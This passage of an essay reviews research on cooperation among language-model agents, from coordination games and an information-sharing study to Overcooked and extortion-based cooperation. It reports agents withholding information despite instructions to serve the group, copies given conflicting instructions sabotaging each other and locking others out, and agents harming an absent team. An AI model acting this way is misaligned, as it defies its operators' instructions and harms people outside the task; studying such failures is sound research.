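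If the players have agreed on a code, signalling with the light earns 10. If they haven't, the second player is as likely to misread the signal as to read it correctly, so guessing earns 0 on average, and the first player should remove the wall for a guaranteed 5. Each player can also stop early for a small reward. Many leading models made up a code instead of removing the wall. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as the natural signal for cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for dog.

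Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy, which should have helped. Instead, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. Otherwise it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Two much smaller models had played correctly before being told about copies, and newer models or models that reasoned more weren't reliably better. Giving all the players the same written principles for coordination did help, and they then consistently took the certain 5. No player gained from the failures, so the problem seems to lie in how the models reason about a partner.

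Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to measure skill and motive separately in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of a model each have two tasks at a time, and each task needs four pieces of information that other agents may hold. Sending a piece carries no penalty, and the sender keeps a copy. Every agent is told to maximise the group's revenue, but its own earnings depend only on the tasks it completes. With perfect play, the group finishes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

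To test the agents' willingness to share, the researchers had the system make all the requests, so the agents only had to answer them. To test their skill, the researchers had the system answer every request, so the agents only had to ask for what they needed and hand in finished work. The table shows the tasks that five of the eight models completed, as a percentage of perfect play.

| | Agents do everything | System asks, agents share | System shares, agents ask |
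|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but lacked skill at asking and finishing. OpenAI's o3 performed almost perfectly when it didn't have to share, but very poorly when it did. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and some other models withheld information they could have sent at no loss to themselves. A small payment for sharing improved these models' performance, while explicit instructions roughly doubled the performance of the less skilled ones. The agents' private notes also suggested deliberate choices more than misunderstandings, although a model may write notes that rationalise a choice without having caused it.

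The result for o3-mini makes the diagnosis less certain. When its copies made their own requests, they answered about 95% of those requests and finished half the possible tasks. When the system made the requests for them, they finished only 17%. Agents that didn't want to share should have refused in both cases, so the large number of automatic requests may have changed how they behaved.

Even so, telling models to serve the group evidently doesn't make all of them act as if they wanted it to succeed. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But Wentworth and Lorell assume a chef who already has the shared goal, and an instruction may not be enough to give a model that goal.

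Agents conflict more openly when they receive different instructions. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The copies soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some, one agent had first locked the others out. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled.

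The three copies had identical training and, presumably, the same general inclination to be helpful, but these didn't make up for the lack of a common goal. The agents reached truces when they recognised that the others were following different instructions and weren't hostile, and many then asked a person to decide.

### Strangers and outsiders

The people in the Overcooked studies were strangers to the agents but earned points from the same soups, so an agent that stepped aside for them was still serving its own goal. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns teammates like these, and it can't show whether a shared goal makes agents careful with anyone who doesn't share it.

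Overcooked offers one example of a person whose wishes the score didn't reflect. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers someone who dislikes onions and wants to cook tomato soup, in a kitchen where onion soup is the more efficient way to earn points. The agent spoiled this person's plan because it had trained only with partners that had learned to maximise the score, and none of them had any reason to make tomato soup. Adding more partners of this kind wouldn't have helped, because they would still have been maximising the score, even if their routines differed. The paper proposes adding partners with other preferences to the training, but somebody has to think of those preferences first.

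Choudhury and colleagues found that language-model agents with separate tasks and no shared reward often harmed an absent team when they did each other favours, even though a safe alternative was always available. This is a reason not to treat cooperation as evidence of general restraint. It doesn't refute Wentworth and Lorell, whose prediction concerns agents that have learned to pursue a common goal.

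Agents can also learn to cooperate without a common goal. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained self-interested agents with a varied set of other players. The agents learned to adapt to whomever they met, which made them vulnerable to extortion, and the pressure they then put on each other led them to cooperate. Similarly, a chef returns her colleague's knives because she still needs to borrow his mixer. But this kind of cooperation doesn't protect those who can't apply such pressure, such as an absent team or a taxi driver who can't get into the kitchen.

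Agents that learn to give way to teammates might still do the same for outsiders, much as the agents in the study by Jha and colleagues gave way to people they had never met. They might also do the opposite, since an agent that learns to recognise good partners may learn to ignore everybody else. The training kitchens contained only two cooks and nobody whose interests the score left out, so the study's agents had no chance to learn either behaviour towards outsiders.
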